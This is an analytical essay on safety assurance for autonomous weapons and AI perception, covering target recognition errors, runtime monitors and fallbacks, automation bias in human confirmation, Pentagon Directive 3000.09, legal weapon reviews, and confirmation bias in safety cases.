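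Most of the safety argument could depend on a map of this kind. If people have checked that the marked area contains only military vehicles, software that confuses two of them may waste an explosive but will not kill a civilian. The strike's success is weak evidence that the software is reliable, because a drone that failed half the time would have had a 50% chance of succeeding.

The company that wrote the software describes a separate Arctic test in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The drone looked for three types of vehicle: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. Limiting the types also let it measure distance with an ordinary camera. If a vehicle's real height is H, its height in the image is h pixels and the camera's focal length is f pixels, its distance is

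f × H / h

With f at 1,000, a vehicle 3 metres high that appears 30 pixels tall in the image is 100 metres away. A car 1.5 metres high that appears the same size is 50 metres away. If the software mistakes the car for the taller vehicle, it also gets the position wrong, placing the car at twice its true distance.

When the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit if it detects the target again. By then another vehicle of the same type could be there. Scaleout acknowledges that new terrain, camouflage and new types of target make a fixed model less accurate. Its remedy is to retrain the model on data from the field and send the update to the drones automatically. This may well improve recognition, but every update produces a model that nobody has verified.

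### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks a system in use and triggers a fallback when an assumption seems to have failed. Antonante and colleagues built monitors that compare the outputs of different parts of a car's perception system. Suppose the laser scanner detects an obstacle, the camera doesn't, and the program that combines their results includes the obstacle in its output. The monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the disagreement, which here could be a missed detection by the camera.

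In simulations with Baidu's driving software, the monitors gave enough warning to stop the car before a crash in realistic scenarios, and typically ran in under five milliseconds. However, the smallest explanation is not always the right one, and the monitors raise no alarm when sensors fail in the same way, for example in fog.

Whether a monitor makes a system safer also depends on the fallback. Let p be the chance of a dangerous perception failure on a trip, d the share of these failures that the monitor catches, a the chance of a false alarm, and h the chance that the fallback itself causes harm. If every failure the monitor misses leads to harm, the total chance of harm is about

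p(1 − d) + (pd + a)h

Suppose p is one in 10,000, d is 90% and a is one in 100. If the fallback causes harm one time in 1,000, the total is about one in 50,000, a fifth of what it would be without a monitor. If the fallback causes harm one time in 100, the total is about one in 9,000, slightly worse than without a monitor.

Stopping a car can cause harm. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. Choosing a safe fallback may also require perception. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Staying where it was would have been safer, but to choose correctly the system needed to detect that she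 was under the car.

Holding fire has the same problem. When a drone is hunting soldiers, holding fire is usually safest for the people below, although the drone still has to land somewhere with its explosive. But it may be fatal for a ship under missile attack. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark*, whose automatic defensive gun was not set to fire, and killed 37 sailors.

### Human confirmation

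The benefit of asking a person to confirm each target depends on how often that person rejects the machine's mistakes. Someone who understands surrender and farm tools may still approve a wrong target.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Those without a computer aid responded to 97% of certain events, while those with a usually correct aid responded to only 59% of the same events when it failed to alert them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they took it about 65% of the time, although reliable instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

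A more recent experiment is closer to the case of weapons. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed volunteers a rapid series of images marked as enemies or allies, then asked them to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

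These volunteers were not soldiers and could not look at the image again. It can also be reasonable to listen to a second opinion when you are unsure. But an operator with a few seconds of poor video is in a similar position. Training may help. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft and found that overreliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI, and lower among those who knew more.

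The time available for human review also matters. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. In May, the Pentagon's chief AI officer had presented faster targeting to the House as an achievement of Maven, the military's AI-based targeting and planning software (Stanley, 2026).

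The detector in the earlier example flagged 1,098 people, of whom 999 were civilians. An operator who spent 20 seconds on each would need about six hours. If he rejected 90% of the false flags, he would still approve attacks on about 100 civilians. Skitka and colleagues' volunteers resisted only 35% of wrong recommendations, and at that rate he would approve attacks on about 650.

Requests for confirmation also tend to arrive together, because the same conditions affect many machines at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent remote staff a surge of requests about traffic lights that had gone dark. Waymo said this caused a backlog, and some cars blocked streets while they waited.

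An assurance case that relies on an operator should include the operator's measured performance. Airports check whether screeners are paying attention by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures they see. An army could similarly insert recorded video of civilians, falsely flagged as fighters, into an operator's queue during exercises.

American policy may be moving away from confirmation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true because the doctrine describes the future. A person who only monitors must notice a mistake unprompted and intervene before the weapon fires, which is the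 kind of task the volunteers in the flight experiment did badly.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version appears to be the latest published. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews, but Oliverio's September article still cites the 2023 version as the rule. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order says fielded systems should be robust, steerable and controllable.

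The 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its testing rules have much in common with an assurance case:

- Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the system under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
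- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions.
- The design must reduce both the likelihood and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.
- After a change to the system, testers must check that its safety features still work, and they must test again if the operating conditions change substantially.

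The directive sets no maximum error rate. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that defend ships and bases against fast or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects, not people.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Tsotniashvili, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), objects that the executive branch can waive, reinterpret or quietly revise such directives without Congress. The directive also contains little about software that only recommends targets to a person. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal that would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for such software.

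### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I* requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They do not have to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews, and a waiver under Directive 3000.09 does not remove that duty.

For a weapon that relies on learned perception, lawyers need to know how often it errs and under what conditions, and they cannot learn this from the design documents. Conn and colleagues propose that developers keep a record of each autonomous capability throughout a weapon's life, covering its intended uses, known risks, test questions and the training its operators need. For a system that recognises people, their questions include whether it can tell that someone is wounded, surrendering or out of action, and whether it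 will lead people to change their appearance and behaviour.

Speed can conflict with this. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

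The memo's purpose is reasonable, since soldiers without counter-drone weapons may die while they wait for approval. Ten days may be enough to read good test results. But with learned software, people can disagree about what counts as a material change. A retrained model in the same casing may make different mistakes, and so may an unchanged model in a new country.

### Two cases side by side

One assurance case might claim that a drone used against infantry recognises surrender, and another that a ship's defensive weapon engages only incoming missiles in a cleared sea area.

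| | Recognising surrender | Engaging only missiles |
|---|---|---|
| What perception must establish | Whether a person expresses surrender, and whether he then commits a hostile act | Whether an object's speed, course, height and radar echo fit a missile attacking the ship |
| Requirement that engineers can test | Hold fire on anyone who shows a signal on a stated list | Fire only at objects whose measurements are within stated ranges |
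| Test evidence needed | Surrenders by many people, at combat distances, in poor light, with hidden limbs and improvised gestures | Target drones that fly like missiles, and recordings of airliners, helicopters and friendly aircraft |
| Evidence for the limits | The user has checked the area for anyone surrendering, and the mission is short | Radar and patrols show that the area is clear and stays clear |
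| Fallback | Hold fire and accept the possible loss of the drone | Alert the crew and hand over control, because holding fire may sink the ship |
| Human confirmation | Possible with a radio link and enough time | A supervisor may have a minute or less to intervene |
| Main doubts left over | Unlisted gestures, unconscious people, signals the camera cannot see | Stray aircraft that resemble missiles, false radar echoes, unfamiliar missiles |

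A machine that never fired would satisfy both claims, so each case also needs a claim that the weapon does its job.

For the missile case, much of the test evidence is easy to collect. Airliners broadcast their identity, so the navy could run the software on recorded radar tracks, without connecting it to a gun, and count how often it labelled an airliner a missile. European airspace handles roughly 30,000 flights a day, so about 100 days of traffic would supply three million tracks. If the software made no errors and the tracks were independent, that would be enough to put the error rate below one in a million. But most of the tracks would be easy cases, since airliners rarely fly low and fast towards a ship, so the navy would have to stage the difficult ones.

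A precise target profile can still be wrong. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. British investigators found the criteria for this class too broad for the missiles Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Operating in a cleared area would have prevented the mistake only if friendly aircraft had also been kept out.

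Even so, people have removed most of the difficult questions from the missile case before the software starts. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the most urgent issue is the use of modern AI in a wider range of settings than earlier, more bounded autonomous weapons were used in.

The developers cannot use the same shortcut in the surrender case, because recordings of real surrenders are scarce and no transponder signals that a person has surrendered. They could support a narrower claim, that the drone holds fire on people who raise both hands in full view within 50 metres by day. This behaviour would be a useful extra safeguard, but it would not show that the drone can comply with Article 41, because the doubts in the table would remain. The developers could leave those doubts in the case, but the people at risk would have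 had no say in accepting them.

### The risk of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases because people arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wants engineers to look for ways it could be unsafe.

Anyone who defends safety cases has to account for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had one. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

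Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them with the people who operate the aircraft, and calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Defenders of safety cases add that engineers who write no argument have the same bias, and that without a written argument outsiders find it harder to see which assumption failed. Both points are fair, but a long document can also give a weak argument undeserved authority.

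Recording defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, is a more direct remedy. In eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, confidence in a claim grows as the team eliminates these doubts, not as it collects favourable results. A biased team can still list only the doubts it knows how to answer. An independent assessor helps if the developer cannot choose a more agreeable one. Safety performance indicators help because a bad result in use contradicts the claim no matter who wrote it. There is little controlled evidence on how well any of these remedies works.

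For weapons, evidence from use may come too late, so assurance depends more on people who try to show that the weapon is unreliable before it is deployed. An army could pay a separate team for every failure it finds and have that team write the case against the weapon. To test a surrender detector, the team could recruit people who know nothing about the software and give them no instruction except to surrender.
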